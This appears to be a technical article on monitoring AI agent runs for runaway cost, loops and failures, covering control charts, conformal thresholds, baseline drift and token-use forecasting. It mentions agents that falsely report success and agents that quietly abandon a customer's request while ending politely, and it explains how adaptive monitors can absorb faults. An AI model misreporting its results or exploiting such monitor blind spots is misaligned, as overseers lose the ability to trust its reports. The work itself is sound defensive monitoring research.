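The lower threshold finds three times as many failures in this example, but someone has to review 19% of all runs. Setting it also requires reliable records of which runs succeeded, and an agent that falsely reports success can get its failed runs into the baseline. If the failures happened mostly on hard tasks, leaving them out, like dropping censored runs, will make the monitor flag many legitimate attempts at hard tasks.

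A reasonable compromise for detecting runaway runs is to remove from the baseline only those runs in which somebody found a specific fault, such as a loop or a broken tool. Ordinary failures, such as runs in which the agent tried a sensible fix that didn't work, stay in because they are part of normal operation. For predicting failure, a baseline of only successful runs makes more sense.

### A reviewed set-up phase

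Factories have long used control charts, which plot measurements in time order and mark the limits of normal variation. Engineers study past data and choose a baseline in Phase I, then start routine monitoring in Phase II. *An Overview of Phase I Analysis for Process Improvement and Monitoring* (Jones-Farmer, Woodall and colleagues, 2014) reviews the first phase and quotes Walter Shewhart, a pioneer of these charts, who thought choosing the sample was usually the hardest part of the job.

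The usual procedure carries over well to agents:

1. Plot the runs in order of time and calculate trial limits.
2. Investigate every run outside the limits.
3. Remove a run only if somebody finds a specific cause and fixes it.
4. Recalculate the limits, and repeat until the remaining runs look like normal operation.

Jones-Farmer and colleagues warn against automatically deleting outlying points, because the assumed distribution could be wrong and the points could be ordinary variation. Even when the data follow a normal distribution with known parameters, 50 sound points have a 12.6% chance of producing at least one false signal at 3σ. Raw costs with a spread of 1.34 exceed the 3σ threshold about 1% of the time, which raises the chance for 50 sound runs to about 39%.

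Because outliers are common in historical data, robust estimates and a careful review are recommended. The sample should cover enough time to include both slow and fast variation. Two weeks of records can easily leave out month-end reports or a quarterly release. If a plot shows that the usual level shifted halfway through the sample, combining both halves would be a mistake.

### How normal runs change

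Even a well-reviewed baseline goes out of date. Anthropic found that the 99.9th percentile of the time Claude Code spent working on one user message rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The median stayed near 45 seconds, and nearly all percentiles below the 99th were also fairly stable. A monitor that checked only the median for drift would have missed the change, and a 25-minute threshold meant to flag one run in 1,000 would have produced more and more alarms.

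The increase was smooth across model releases. Anthropic thinks users were gaining trust and trying more ambitious tasks while the product improved. The longest runs became somewhat shorter after mid-January. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people may have returned from holiday hobby projects to more limited work tasks. A change in who uses an agent can therefore move the threshold in either direction.

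User habits also affect the records. New users interrupted Claude Code on about 5% of messages and experienced users on about 9%, so the share of censored runs can rise as a team gains experience. Experienced users also approved all actions automatically in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. Automatic approval removes the time spent waiting for the user from a run's elapsed time.

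Changing the harness can greatly increase the number of steps in a normal run. In *Beyond Token Savings*, one context-shortening method increased the average number of model calls by about 180% for Qwen and 152% for Devstral on Terminal-Bench tasks that agents solved both with and without it. A baseline from before such a change would cause a large share of sound runs to be flagged.

Harness faults can also last for weeks. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026) summarises how Anthropic traced two months of complaints to three faults in the harness and none in the models. One change was supposed to clear the agent's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour, but a bug made the harness clear it again on every later turn. This made the agent forgetful and repetitive. A monitor that updates its baseline only when the model's version changes would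 have treated runs from before and after the bug as comparable.

Providers may also change a model without announcing it. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes how developers complained in March 2023 that GPT-4 had changed, and says the change came to light through forum posts about a week after it began. Error alerts wouldn't catch such a change because the model still returns answers. The paper therefore recommends tracking measures such as the distribution of output lengths.

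Testing the model directly for silent changes is cheaper. A language model picks each token from a list of probabilities, and some providers return part of that list. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that repeatedly sending one token, requesting one in return and comparing the probabilities could reveal even a single step of additional training. This is much better evidence than a changed answer, because two answers from the same model can differ by chance. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) relies on changed answers when it treats code that passed its tests one day and failed one the next as a sign of silent changes.

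### Rolling windows and resets

A rolling window uses only recent runs, such as those from the last eight weeks. It adapts to most changes without anyone identifying the cause, but it also adapts to faults. For example, if an agent adds notes to a memory file and never deletes any, its cost might rise by 2% a week. The runs in an eight-week window are four weeks old on average, so a new run would cost only about 8% more than the window's typical run. With a spread of 1.34, a threshold meant to flag 5% of runs would flag about 8%. After a year, the cost would be 2.8 times its starting level, but alarms would be no more frequent than in the second month.

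AWS's adaptive bands can adjust to a fault that develops slowly and so miss it, which is why AWS also uses a separate detector to monitor the bill for gradual increases. A simpler safeguard is to compare the median of the current window with a fixed baseline from the reviewed set-up phase, using the same prices for both.

Resetting the baseline at each version change avoids mixing old and new behaviour, but it works only if someone records the change. It can also leave too little data. If a harness gets a new release every week, a nightly job has at most seven runs per release, fewer than the 19 needed for a conformal 5% threshold. Resets make most sense for a new model or a major harness change, with a drift check across smaller updates.

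### Detecting a gradual shift

CUSUM and EWMA charts combine evidence from many runs, which lets them detect a shift too small to make any single run look unusual. Both start from z, the distance of a run's log cost from the baseline mean, measured in standard deviations. A CUSUM chart for increases keeps the sum

C = max(0, previous C + z − 0.5)

and raises an alarm when C exceeds a limit, often 5. Ordinary runs pull the sum back towards zero, while a sustained increase makes it grow.

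With a spread of 1.34, an increase of one standard deviation means runs cost 34% more. If log costs follow a normal curve, the CUSUM chart detects this increase after about 10 runs on average, while a 3σ threshold on single runs takes about 44. The chart also raises fewer false alarms, about one in 930 runs, compared with about one in 740 for the threshold. If the job runs nightly, the chart would usually detect the growing memory file within three months, by which time the cost would have risen by about a quarter.

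An EWMA chart tracks a weighted average, E = λz + (1 − λ) × previous E, so each run's influence fades gradually. With λ = 0.2 and the usual limit of three standard deviations of E, the chart raises an alarm when E reaches about 1. A smaller λ lets it detect smaller shifts but makes it slower to respond to large ones. Keeping the baseline fixed matters much more than which of the two charts is used, because a baseline that moves with the data hides the shift.

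Neither chart would reliably detect the change in Claude Code, where only the longest runs became longer. To detect such a change, a monitor can track the share of new runs that exceed a high quantile of past runs. If 1% of runs used to take over ten minutes and 3% do now, very long runs have become more common, even if the average is the same.

### Adaptive conformal methods

Adaptive conformal methods change the working value of α after every run. A common rule is

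new α = old α + γ × (target rate − A),

where A is 1 if the monitor flagged the run and 0 if it didn't. With a target of 5% and γ = 0.01, each flag lowers α by 0.0095 and each unflagged run raises it by 0.0005. One flag therefore balances 19 unflagged runs, and over a long period the monitor flags close to 5% of runs however the data change.

Adjusting the threshold to flag a fixed share of runs keeps reviewers' workload steady, but it is a weakness in a fault detector. If a broken tool makes half of all runs loop, the method keeps raising the threshold until the monitor flags only 5% of runs again. The team should therefore also monitor the threshold and α, because a rising threshold and falling α are then the evidence of the fault. Leaving flagged runs that turn out to be bad out of the record would help, if somebody reviews them quickly.

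No single method handles all of these problems. A workable combination is to judge individual runs with a rolling window or adaptive rule, detect slow changes with a CUSUM chart against a fixed baseline, and reset the baseline after known major changes.

### Starting again without history

When a team switches its agent to a new model, all the runs on record come from earlier models. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending the agent, discarding the old baseline and building a new one in a validation run before the agent returns to service. These steps may be justified for an agent that moves money, but they are harder to justify for one that drafts release notes.

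A fixed set of test tasks can supply a first baseline within hours. *RADE* (2026) recommends running such a set after every update to find requests that now have a different outcome, and the same runs can show how cost has changed:

1. Run both the old and the new model on the same tasks.
2. For each task, subtract the old run's log cost from the new run's.
3. Average the differences and convert the result into a ratio.
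4. Multiply the old thresholds by that ratio.

Comparing the models task by task cancels differences in difficulty. With a spread of 1.34 between repeats, the log difference for one task has a standard deviation of 0.293 × √2 = 0.41. Averaged over 20 tasks, it has a standard error of 0.093, so the ratio is accurate to within a factor of about 1.2 in 95% of cases. The real uncertainty is larger, because a new model may save a lot on some tasks and nothing on others. The ratio also doesn't show whether the new model varies more between repeats, so the first thresholds should be somewhat generous.

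Partial pooling can then combine this estimate with the new model's live runs as they come in. Another option is a self-starting chart, which checks each run and also uses it to update the baseline. Jones-Farmer and colleagues consider these charts useful when data arrive slowly and there is little history, but warn that faults at the start can badly distort the estimates. If a new model loops on its first three jobs, looping becomes the baseline. Someone should therefore review the early runs individually, then re-examine the whole set once there are enough of them. Running the chart backwards from the newest run can also help, because it checks the early runs against a baseline built from later ones.

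## How can a monitor judge a run that has not finished?

All the thresholds described so far apply to the total steps, time or cost of a finished run. The simplest way to use them on a run in progress is to compare its running totals with them after every step.

If a monitor has a 5% false alarm rate when it checks a run's total once at the end, the rate stays at 5% when it checks the running total after every step, however many steps the run has. A running total can only rise, so it passes the threshold at some point exactly when the final total is above the threshold. The monitor therefore flags the same runs as it would at the end, only sooner.

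The flag still comes late. For a job with a median of 20 steps and a geometric standard deviation of 1.34, the 5% threshold is about 32 steps. If the agent gets stuck in a loop at step 4, it wastes about 30 steps before the monitor flags the run. In a mixed group with the same median but a geometric standard deviation of 3, the threshold is 122 steps and the agent wastes nearly 120. The last wasted steps are also the most expensive, because the context keeps growing.

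### Why revised forecasts add false alarms

A monitor can warn earlier by forecasting the run's final total after every step and flagging the run when the forecast passes the threshold. But the forecast can rise and then fall again.

Ouyang and colleagues traced the predicted token total through one bug fix. The forecast started at 195,000 tokens and rose to 282,000 after the 14th model call, when the agent couldn't reproduce the bug because of a name that NumPy, a Python library, had removed. One call later the agent had a workaround, and the forecast fell to 252,000. The run ended at 243,000. A monitor that checked every forecast against a threshold of 260,000 tokens would have flagged the run at call 14, even though the first forecast and the final total were both below the threshold.

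Each revision is another chance of a false alarm. If a run had 20 forecasts, each with an independent 5% chance of passing the threshold by mistake, the combined rate would be

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

Successive forecasts share most of their evidence, so the real rate is lower, but it is still above 5%.

Flagging runs early can raise the false alarm rate even if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, so that exactly 30% of the runs given a 30% chance of exceeding the threshold do exceed it. Suppose the threshold is the 95th percentile of sound runs and the monitor flags a run once its forecast chance of exceeding the threshold reaches 50%. If the forecast changes gradually, every run that ends above the threshold reaches 50% on the way, and these make up 5% of sound runs. But half of the runs that reach 50% end below the threshold, so the monitor flags 10% of sound runs, twice as many as if it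 had waited for runs to exceed the threshold.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with a different kind of score. After each tool call, a language model estimated how likely an agent was to answer correctly, and the test flagged the run if the estimate ever dropped below 40%. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, the test flagged 60% of the runs that would have succeeded, although the intended limit was 40%. On a set of medical questions, the false alarm rate stayed within the limit. Repeated checks do not explain all of the excess on HotpotQA, because flagging runs with an estimated chance of success below 40% does not necessarily keep the false alarm rate below 40%, even with a single check.

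### A threshold for the highest forecast

The remedy is to apply the same repeated checks to the past runs:

1. For each sound past run, compute the forecast after every step, using only what the monitor would have known at that step.
2. Record the highest of these forecasts.
3. Apply the conformal rule to the recorded maxima, and use the result as the threshold at every step of a new run.

A new run passes the threshold at some step if and only if its highest forecast does, so the usual argument about ranks applies to each run's highest forecast. As with other scores, nineteen past runs are enough for an average false alarm rate of 5%, provided nobody used them to build the forecasts. A running total is highest at the end of the run, so for totals the method gives the ordinary threshold for finished runs.

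Sadhuka and colleagues use a stricter version that adds a confidence level. With confidence 1 − δ that the false alarm rate is at most α, it needs at least

n = ln δ / ln(1 − α)

sound past runs, rounded up. For 5% and 95% confidence that is 59, the same number as in Wilks's formula. The average false alarm rate is at most α + δ, so a team that wants to keep it at 5% can set α to 4.5% and δ to 0.5%, the proportions that Sadhuka and colleagues use. This takes 116 runs.

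The drawback is a higher threshold. Forecasts are usually least accurate near the start, so a few extreme early forecasts can set the threshold for the whole run. Dividing each forecast's distance from its usual value by the typical error at that step reduces this problem. The method allows this scaling because the score can be any function of the run so far.

The share of bad runs the monitor catches depends heavily on the score it uses. On HotpotQA, with the intended limit at 40%, the method caught 36% of the failing runs with a false alarm rate of 12% when it used the language model's raw estimates. When Sadhuka and colleagues replaced those estimates with a likelihood ratio, it caught 78% with a false alarm rate of 31%. The ratio is how many times more probable the sequence of estimates so far is in a failing run than in a successful one.

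In successful runs, an exact likelihood ratio behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 in a fair game. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20 (Ville's inequality), so a threshold of 20 would keep the false alarm rate to at most 5% without any past runs. But Sadhuka and colleagues have to estimate the ratio from a few hundred past runs, and a variant of this threshold exceeded the intended false alarm rate on two of three datasets. Setting the threshold from the maxima corrects for errors in the estimate. Estimating the ratio also requires records of failed runs, while a method that uses only the maxima needs just successful ones.

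### How much longer will a late run take?

The simplest forecast uses nothing but the length of the run so far. Let S(t) be the share of past runs that took more than t steps. If a run is still going after c steps, the chance that it will pass t steps is

S(t) / S(c),

because S(c) is the share of past runs that got this far and S(t) is the share that also got past t. The *conditional expectation* of the total is the average over the past runs that got past c.

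Suppose ten past runs took 8, 10, 11, 12, 14, 15, 18, 22, 30 and 60 steps. Before a new run starts, its expected total is the average, 20 steps. If it is still going after step 20, only the three past runs that took more than 20 steps are relevant, and their average is 37.3. The run is therefore expected to need about 17 more steps, even though it has already taken as many as the average past run. The chance that it will pass 25 steps has risen from 20% to 0.2/0.3 = 67%.

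Real runs show the same pattern. Ouyang and colleagues give quantiles of token use for 288 bug-fixing runs with GPT-5.4, from which the following table can be calculated:

| Tokens used so far | Share of runs that used more | Median total of those runs | Median still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 234,000 | 234,000 |
| 203,000 | 60% | 357,000 | 154,000 |
| 277,000 | 40% | 440,000 | 163,000 |
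| 440,000 | 20% | 604,000 | 164,000 |

After a run has used 203,000 tokens, the expected number of tokens remaining does not fall as the run continues. Part of the reason is that these runs cover 144 different tasks, and a longer run is more likely to be working on a large task.

Whether the expected remainder falls or rises depends on the tail of the distribution. The next table gives the median number of steps still to come for three distributions, all with a median of 20 steps:

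| Steps so far | Normal curve, σ = 6 | Log-normal, spread 1.34 | Log-normal, spread 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 22 |
| 30 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 25 |
| 40 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 28 |
| 80 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 40 |

The expected remaining time shrinks as a run gets later if the curve has a thin tail, like the normal curve's, but grows if the tail is heavy. An overdue run may therefore need only another minute under the thin-tailed curve, but have most of its time still ahead under the heavy-tailed one. The first two columns are nearly the same at 20 steps, so we can't tell from ordinary runs which curve is right.

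A thin tail can be especially misleading if a few runs get stuck. Suppose 99% of runs follow the middle column and 1% loop until they reach a hard limit. About half of the runs still going at step 40 would then be stuck. A forecast based only on runs that don't get stuck would predict three more steps for every run still going, including the stuck ones.

The records also include few very long runs, which are the ones the monitor most needs to forecast well. Of 100 past runs, only five are longer than the 95th percentile, and the forecast for any run past that point depends on those five. Beyond the longest past run, S(c) is zero and the formula is undefined.

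A forecast based only on a run's length so far can't give a better early warning than a lower threshold. A run's chance of passing the 95th percentile reaches 50% when only 10% of past runs were longer than its current length, since 0.05/0.10 = 0.5. Flagging runs at that point is the same as setting the threshold at the 90th percentile. A better forecast has to use other evidence from the run.

### Extrapolating from progress

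Computing clusters have long used progress to judge unfinished tasks. MapReduce splits a job into many small tasks that run on different machines, and the job has to wait for the slowest one. Hadoop, an open-source version of MapReduce, therefore starts a second copy of any task that seems slow. It gives each task a progress score between 0 and 1. *Improving MapReduce Performance in Heterogeneous Environments* (Zaharia, Konwinski and colleagues, 2008) examines a version of Hadoop that counted a task as slow if it had run for at least a minute and its score was more than 0.2 below the average for its kind.

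This rule failed badly when the score didn't match the work. One kind of task has three phases, each worth a third of the score, but the first phase, copying data over the network, usually takes the longest. Once about 30% of these tasks have finished, the average score is

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1/3 = 0.53.

Every task still copying had a score of at most 0.33, so the rule counted all of them as slow, including those that were doing well. On 900 machines, Hadoop started second copies of 80% of these tasks. The rule also could not flag a task with a score above 0.8, because such a score could never be 0.2 below the average.

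Zaharia and colleagues replaced the rule with an estimate of the time left, which is

(1 − progress) / (progress per second).

The LATE scheduler takes the slowest quarter of tasks by progress rate and copies those with the most time left. Copies can use at most 10% of the available slots. On a cluster of 243 virtual machines with uneven speeds, jobs finished 27% faster on average with LATE than with Hadoop's rule.

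The estimate of remaining time assumes a steady rate of progress. Zaharia and colleagues give the example of a task that gains 5% per second up to 50% and then slows to 1% per second. After 10 seconds, the estimate is 10 more seconds, but the task needs 50. They considered this rare in MapReduce, where most tasks either keep a steady pace or speed up.

Agents have the opposite tendency, since each step costs more than the one before. The agent in the earlier example, which starts with 5,000 tokens and adds 2,000 per step, uses 140,000 tokens in its first ten steps. Doubling that gives 280,000 for a 20-step job, but the actual total is 480,000. Agents also lack a reliable progress score. A to-do list is the closest thing to one, but the agent writes the list itself and can add items at any time.

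Comparing tasks that run at the same time is still useful for elapsed time. If the model provider is slow one evening, all the runs slow down together, so the comparison wouldn't flag any of them for that reason.

### How TokenCast forecasts a run

TokenCast, the predictor that Ouyang and colleagues developed, models the growing context directly. It divides a run into segments of one or more model calls. If the first call of a segment reads L tokens, TokenCast records three numbers for the segment:

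- n, the number of calls
- g, the growth of the context from the start of the segment to the start of the next
- b, the residual, which is the segment's total tokens minus n × L

The total for a segment is therefore nL + b. The residual contains the model's output and the extra reading caused by growth within the segment. When segment B follows segment A, their combined record is

n = n_A + n_B
g = g_A + g_B
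b = b_A + b_B + n_B × g_A.

The last term is needed because B's starting context is g_A tokens longer than A's, and each of B's calls rereads those tokens.

Suppose five calls read 10,000, 12,000, 14,000, 16,000 and 18,000 tokens, and each writes 500. The first three calls form segment A and the last two form segment B:

| | Starting context | n | g | b | Total, nL + b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
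| A | 10,000 | 3 | 6,000 | 7,500 | 37,500 |
| B | 16,000 | 2 | 4,000 | 3,000 | 35,000 |
| A and B | 10,000 | 5 | 10,000 | 22,500 | 72,500 |

The combined residual is 7,500 + 3,000 + 2 × 6,000 = 22,500, and the total of 72,500 matches the sum of the two segments. Without the last term, the total would be 12,000 too low. If B had 20 calls instead of two, that term would be 120,000. An agent that opens a large file early can therefore end with a much higher total than another agent that has used the same number of tokens so far.

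TokenCast makes two forecasts of the remaining tokens. The direct forecast predicts them as a single number. The compositional forecast works in stages:

1. Predict n, g and b for the current or next segment.
2. Add the predicted growth to the current context, which gives the starting context for the rest of the run.
3. Predict n and b for the rest of the run from that starting point.
4. Combine the two records with the rule above.

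A final model takes both forecasts and their difference as input and produces a corrected forecast. TokenCast adds this forecast to the tokens already used, and repeats the whole process after every call.

All of these models consist of many small decision trees, so forecasting involves no language model. For bug fixes with GPT-5.4, TokenCast made about 20 forecasts per run in a total of 33 milliseconds. An error in the predicted growth is repeated in every later call, so TokenCast gives such errors more weight in training. It also uses predicted rather than true starting points to train the model that forecasts the rest of the run, because the true ones aren't available during a run.

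After a call, the most useful evidence for the forecast was the size of the latest prompt, the number of unfinished items on the agent's to-do list and the number of calls without progress. TokenCast counts an edit, a test, an update to the list or a completed item as progress. Adjusting a baseline for these features would hide a loop, but here they affect only the forecast, not the threshold.

A forecast of a run's total tokens can warn earlier than a running count. In one question-answering run, the agent, using Qwen3.8-27B, had its answer after the first call but couldn't save it because the file already existed. Each further call reread about 130,000 tokens. The forecast rose from 526,000 to 835,000 tokens after the first call, and the run ended at 787,000 after six calls. With a threshold of 700,000 tokens, the forecast would have triggered a warning after the first call, while the running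 count would not have passed the threshold until the sixth.

### How accurate the forecasts are

In Ouyang and colleagues' 11,712 runs of 240 tasks, TokenCast's advantage came almost entirely from updating its forecast during the run. Before a run started, its average error was 2.2% higher than that of the best of four other methods, with the best chosen separately for each model and benchmark. After calls had finished, it was 27.8% lower. For bug fixes with GPT-5.4, TokenCast's forecast of the remaining tokens was off by 80,000 on average, compared with 130,000 for a forecast that always used the median of past runs.

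The compositional forecast was worse than the direct one before the run started but better afterwards. This makes sense because the composition rule needs an actual context to start from.

The 90% ranges contained only 82.0% of outcomes at the start, but 91.2% after calls had finished. The second figure is close to the target, but it counts each forecast separately. The chance that all 20 ranges in a run contain the final total is lower, so a monitor that checks all of them still needs a threshold based on the maxima. The ranges were also wide, averaging 379,000 tokens even after calls had finished.

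A monitor can avoid many false alarms by flagging a run only when the lower end of the range passes the threshold. In the NumPy run, the lower end was 191,000 tokens when the forecast peaked, so a threshold of 260,000 wouldn't have caused an alarm. However, this rule would also take longer to flag a real runaway run.

TokenCast did poorly on new types of task. Ouyang and colleagues trained it on nine of ten application areas and tested it on the tenth. After completed calls, its error was 1.47 times that of the agents' own estimates. The ratio fell to 0.91 with 10 tasks from the new area added to the training data, and to 0.85 with 20. A change of harness also removed most of the benefit. On OpenHands runs, a predictor trained in DeepSeek's harness had 96% of the error of the plain median, compared with 75% for one trained in OpenHands.

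Longer tasks were less of a problem. When the longest fifth of the bug-fixing tasks was left out of the training data, TokenCast's error on those tasks after completed calls was only 7.1% higher than in a random split. But long tasks are different from loops, and all these figures are averages over many runs, so they give little information about how well TokenCast forecasts an agent that is stuck.

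Ouyang and colleagues also replayed the 288 GPT-5.4 bug fixes under seven token budgets to compare two stopping rules. The first rule stopped a run when it had used up the budget. The second stopped it as soon as TokenCast's forecast exceeded the budget. They had adjusted the forecast on other data so that at least as many runs reached their recorded end as under the first rule. In the replay, the second rule used 21.3% fewer tokens on average, and the same share of runs reached their recorded end.

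The saving fell from 34.6% for a budget that only 30% of runs could meet to 7.8% for one that 90% could meet. A monitor for abnormal runs would normally use an even higher threshold, so its overall saving would probably be smaller. The saving on each of the few runs over the limit is still considerable. If both rules stopped the same runs at the loosest budget of 604,000 tokens, TokenCast stopped each of them about 217,000 tokens earlier.

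The replay measured whether runs reached their recorded end, not whether they succeeded. GPT-5.4 had fixed only about 40% of the bugs, so many runs counted as complete had failed. A replay also can't show what an agent would have done if it had known about the budget.

### Asking the agent

The remaining option is to use the agent's own estimate, but these estimates tend to be poor. Among the eight models that Bai and colleagues tested, the highest correlation between estimated and actual token use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens. Those estimates account for about 15% of the variance in actual use.

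All eight models systematically underestimated their token use, especially for input tokens, and their estimates stayed low even when actual use reached the millions. A monitor that uses these estimates as a baseline will flag far too many runs. Setting the threshold from past ratios of actual to estimated tokens corrects the average error, but the tasks that use the most tokens would still cause too many alarms.

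Models varied widely in how many tokens they used to make an estimate. GPT-5.2 used less than 6% of the tokens that the task itself needed, and Sonnet 4.5 used 32%. Two older Claude models used more than twice as many tokens on the estimate as on the task.

Asking an agent again during the run how many tokens it still needs helps little. In tests by Ouyang and colleagues, GPT-5.4's estimates of the tokens remaining in a bug fix were off by 126,000 on average, compared with 130,000 for predictions based on the median of past runs. The ranges that agents gave with 90% confidence contained the actual outcome 77% of the time. In the budget replay, the repeated estimates used an average of 166,000 tokens per run, more than the 134,000 the agent used on the task.

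An agent's estimate is most useful for a new type of job, when there are no records to train a predictor on. A single estimate made before the run starts can show roughly whether the job is large or small. After the first 10 to 20 tasks, a trained predictor is likely to be cheaper and more accurate.

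## Does an unusual run mean that something has gone wrong?

When a monitor flags a run for high consumption, the consumption is sometimes itself the fault, as when an agent gets stuck in a loop. But the agent may instead have failed at its task without looping, done something it wasn't allowed to do, or worked properly on a hard problem. High consumption is strong evidence of a loop but much weaker evidence of failure or misbehaviour.

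### Stuck runs

Suppose 2 runs in 1,000 get stuck and cost more than three times the median. In a comparison group with log-normal costs and a geometric standard deviation of 1.34, fewer than 1 sound run in 10,000 costs that much, so about 96% of the runs above that level are stuck. The far tail is uncertain, but even if ten times as many sound runs cost that much, about 70% of the runs above that level would be stuck.

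In a mixed group with a spread of 3, 16% of sound runs cost more than three times the median, and only about 1% of the runs above that level are stuck. The same multiple of the median can therefore be nearly conclusive evidence of a stuck run in one group and almost no evidence in another.

### Expensive repeats of the same task

The best evidence on cost and failure comes from repeats, because they hold the task and the agent constant. Bai and colleagues ranked each model's four attempts at each bug fix from cheapest to most expensive and compared the success rates. Success rose modestly from the cheapest attempt to the second cheapest, then levelled off. (The paper's introduction says that success falls at the highest cost levels, but the abstract and the results section say that it levels off.)

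The more expensive attempts also contained many more repeated views and edits of the same file. Bai and colleagues take this as a sign of unproductive searching. Some of the increase may simply come from opening more files, which gives an agent more chances to open one of them twice. Rereading a file after editing it can also be good practice.

On average, then, the extra spending brought little or no improvement, but the expensive attempts weren't clearly more likely to fail either. They also weren't very unusual, because one in every four attempts is the most expensive of its set. A monitor with a 1% threshold flags much more extreme runs, and the comparison is little evidence about those.

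The models also used more tokens on the 100 tasks that none of them solved than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was under 500,000 tokens for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, but about 2 million for Kimi K2. Bai and colleagues suggest that models keep trying because they can't reliably detect when a task is beyond their ability. If so, a high cost is a better sign of failure for some models than for others. But this comparison is between different tasks, so there is another possible explanation.

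### Failed runs and hard tasks

Failed coding runs are longer on average than successful ones. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) compares three agents on two sets of bug fixes and finds that failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer and that their lengths varied more. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) finds that failed runs were also longer for all 19 agents it covers, by 14% to 112%.

Hard tasks could produce this pattern on their own, because they take more steps and also fail more often. Here is an invented example in which failed runs are shorter than successful ones on both kinds of task:

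| | Runs | Successful runs | Average steps if successful | Average steps if failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 100 | 90 | 20 | 15 |
| Hard tasks | 100 | 30 | 60 | 50 |
| All tasks | 200 | 120 | 30 | 46 |

Failed runs are about 50% longer overall, because most of them come from the hard tasks.

Something like this seems to happen in real data. *Beyond Resolution Rates* also looks at 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't. On the same task, successful agents took 10% more steps on average than those that failed. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports that this reversal is based on 9,374 runs, and that gathering context and checking the work distinguished successful runs from failed ones.

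However, the reversal comes from comparing different agents. An agent that habitually tests its work will take more steps and probably succeed more often, but this doesn't mean that a longer attempt by the same agent is more likely to succeed. The four repeats by Bai and colleagues address that question more directly, and they show little relationship in either direction once the very cheapest attempts are excluded.

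A monitor therefore faces a trade-off between predicting failure and finding loops. If its baseline pools easy and hard tasks, it will mostly flag runs on hard tasks, many of which fail. These flags do predict failure, but they do so because the tasks are hard, and would even if the agent did nothing odd. A baseline that adjusts for difficulty is much better at finding loops but probably worse at predicting failure.

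A run's length also reveals a failure only well after the step that decided it. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) looks for that step in 47 failed coding runs of between 40 and 100 steps. The median was 28% of the way through, or around step 21 of a typical 75-step run. In four runs, the deciding step came within the first five. In 29 of the 47, the agent later submitted a patch without reaching the step limit.

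### Failures in customer service

The most detailed test of step counts outside coding is in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026). Its dataset, SILENT-Bench, contains runs in which an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline or a shop. A run succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state, whatever the agent told the customer. The main set has 660 runs, of which 64 succeeded.

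The results are given as *AUROC*, the probability that a random failed run scores higher than a random successful one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every failed run scores higher than every successful one.

| Score | All runs | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |

On airline tasks, failing agents worked longer before they gave up, but on retail tasks their transcripts were slightly shorter than those of successful agents. An alert for long transcripts would therefore do worse than chance at detecting failed retail runs.

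The retail values are very uncertain because only 18 of the 64 successes are retail runs, and the other 46 are airline runs. With so few successes, a score unrelated to failure would often fall anywhere between about 0.36 and 0.64, so neither retail value is clearly different from chance.

The combined value of 0.716 is also inflated. Most successes came from airline tasks and most failures from retail tasks, so about 61% of the pairs used to calculate it compare an airline run with a retail run. The value therefore partly measures differences between the two kinds of task, which a monitor that grouped them separately would already account for.

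An AUROC is hard to translate into practice without a threshold. If the scores of failed and successful runs follow normal curves with the same spread, a threshold with a 5% false alarm rate catches the following shares of failures:

- 27% with an AUROC of 0.769
- 20% with 0.716
- 9% with 0.585

The agent in these tests was Llama-3.1-8B, a small, now old model that failed 90% of the time. Better agents may fail in different ways. But transcript length was also an unstable predictor beyond this setup, with an AUROC that ranged from 0.46 to 0.82 across eleven test sets, which also cover arithmetic and questions about financial reports. A team would have to check whether its own long runs fail more often.

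Naagarajan and Streif also conclude that anyone who presents a new failure detector should compare it with transcript length alone. A complicated detector may appear accurate partly because the failed runs in its test set happen to be long.

### Agents that quietly give up

Most failures in SILENT-Bench are omissions, in which the agent stops before the job is done. In one four-step airline run, the agent reasoned, looked up the customer's details, reasoned again and transferred the customer to a human without making the change the customer had asked for. The run caused no error and ended politely. In a smaller set of runs with the same agent, 14 of 34 failed airline runs and 13 of 110 failed retail runs consisted of a single action.

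The monitor that Naagarajan and Streif tested sets its threshold like a consumption monitor, at the 90th percentile of the scores of past successful runs. If the score were the number of steps, a run in which the agent gave up after four steps would score far below the threshold.

Looking for loops doesn't help much either. A detector that counted repeated tool calls found some repetition in only 27% of the failed runs, and in 14% of the successful ones.

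A lower threshold could flag some of these runs, but a short run that ends with a transfer can be correct. Some SILENT-Bench tasks require no change to the database, so a successful run may end the same way as a failed one. Searching for phrases typical of giving up reached an AUROC of only 0.594.

If some failures are unusually long and others unusually short, their effects on the AUROC can also cancel out. A score that measures distance from the usual length in either direction might then detect failures better than the step count. It would still miss an agent that gives up after an ordinary number of steps.

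### A detector with 98% accuracy

Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) report much better results in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*. They recorded runs of two multi-agent systems, a stock-market assistant and a research-writing assistant. From each run they extracted 16 features, including token counts, durations and the numbers of steps, agents and tools.

A classifier built from decision trees, trained on both normal and anomalous runs, reached 98% accuracy on the first system and 95% on the second. A method trained only on normal runs reached 96% and 90%. Step, tool and agent counts were consistently among the most important features and ranked above duration.

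Much of this apparently strong support for monitoring step counts comes from how Pathak and colleagues labelled the runs. They called a run anomalous if it contained an error, a departure from the path that an annotator expected, or a "cycle", which they defined as any agent or tool being called more than once. The stock-market assistant has 3 agents and 9 tools, so a run with 13 or more agent and tool calls must repeat at least one of them and is therefore an anomaly by definition.

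About half of the anomalous stock-market runs had a cycle. An unexpected extra call would usually also count as a departure from the path. The classifier was therefore using counts to predict a label that was partly based on counts. By the same definition, a coding agent that opened two files with the same tool would count as malfunctioning.

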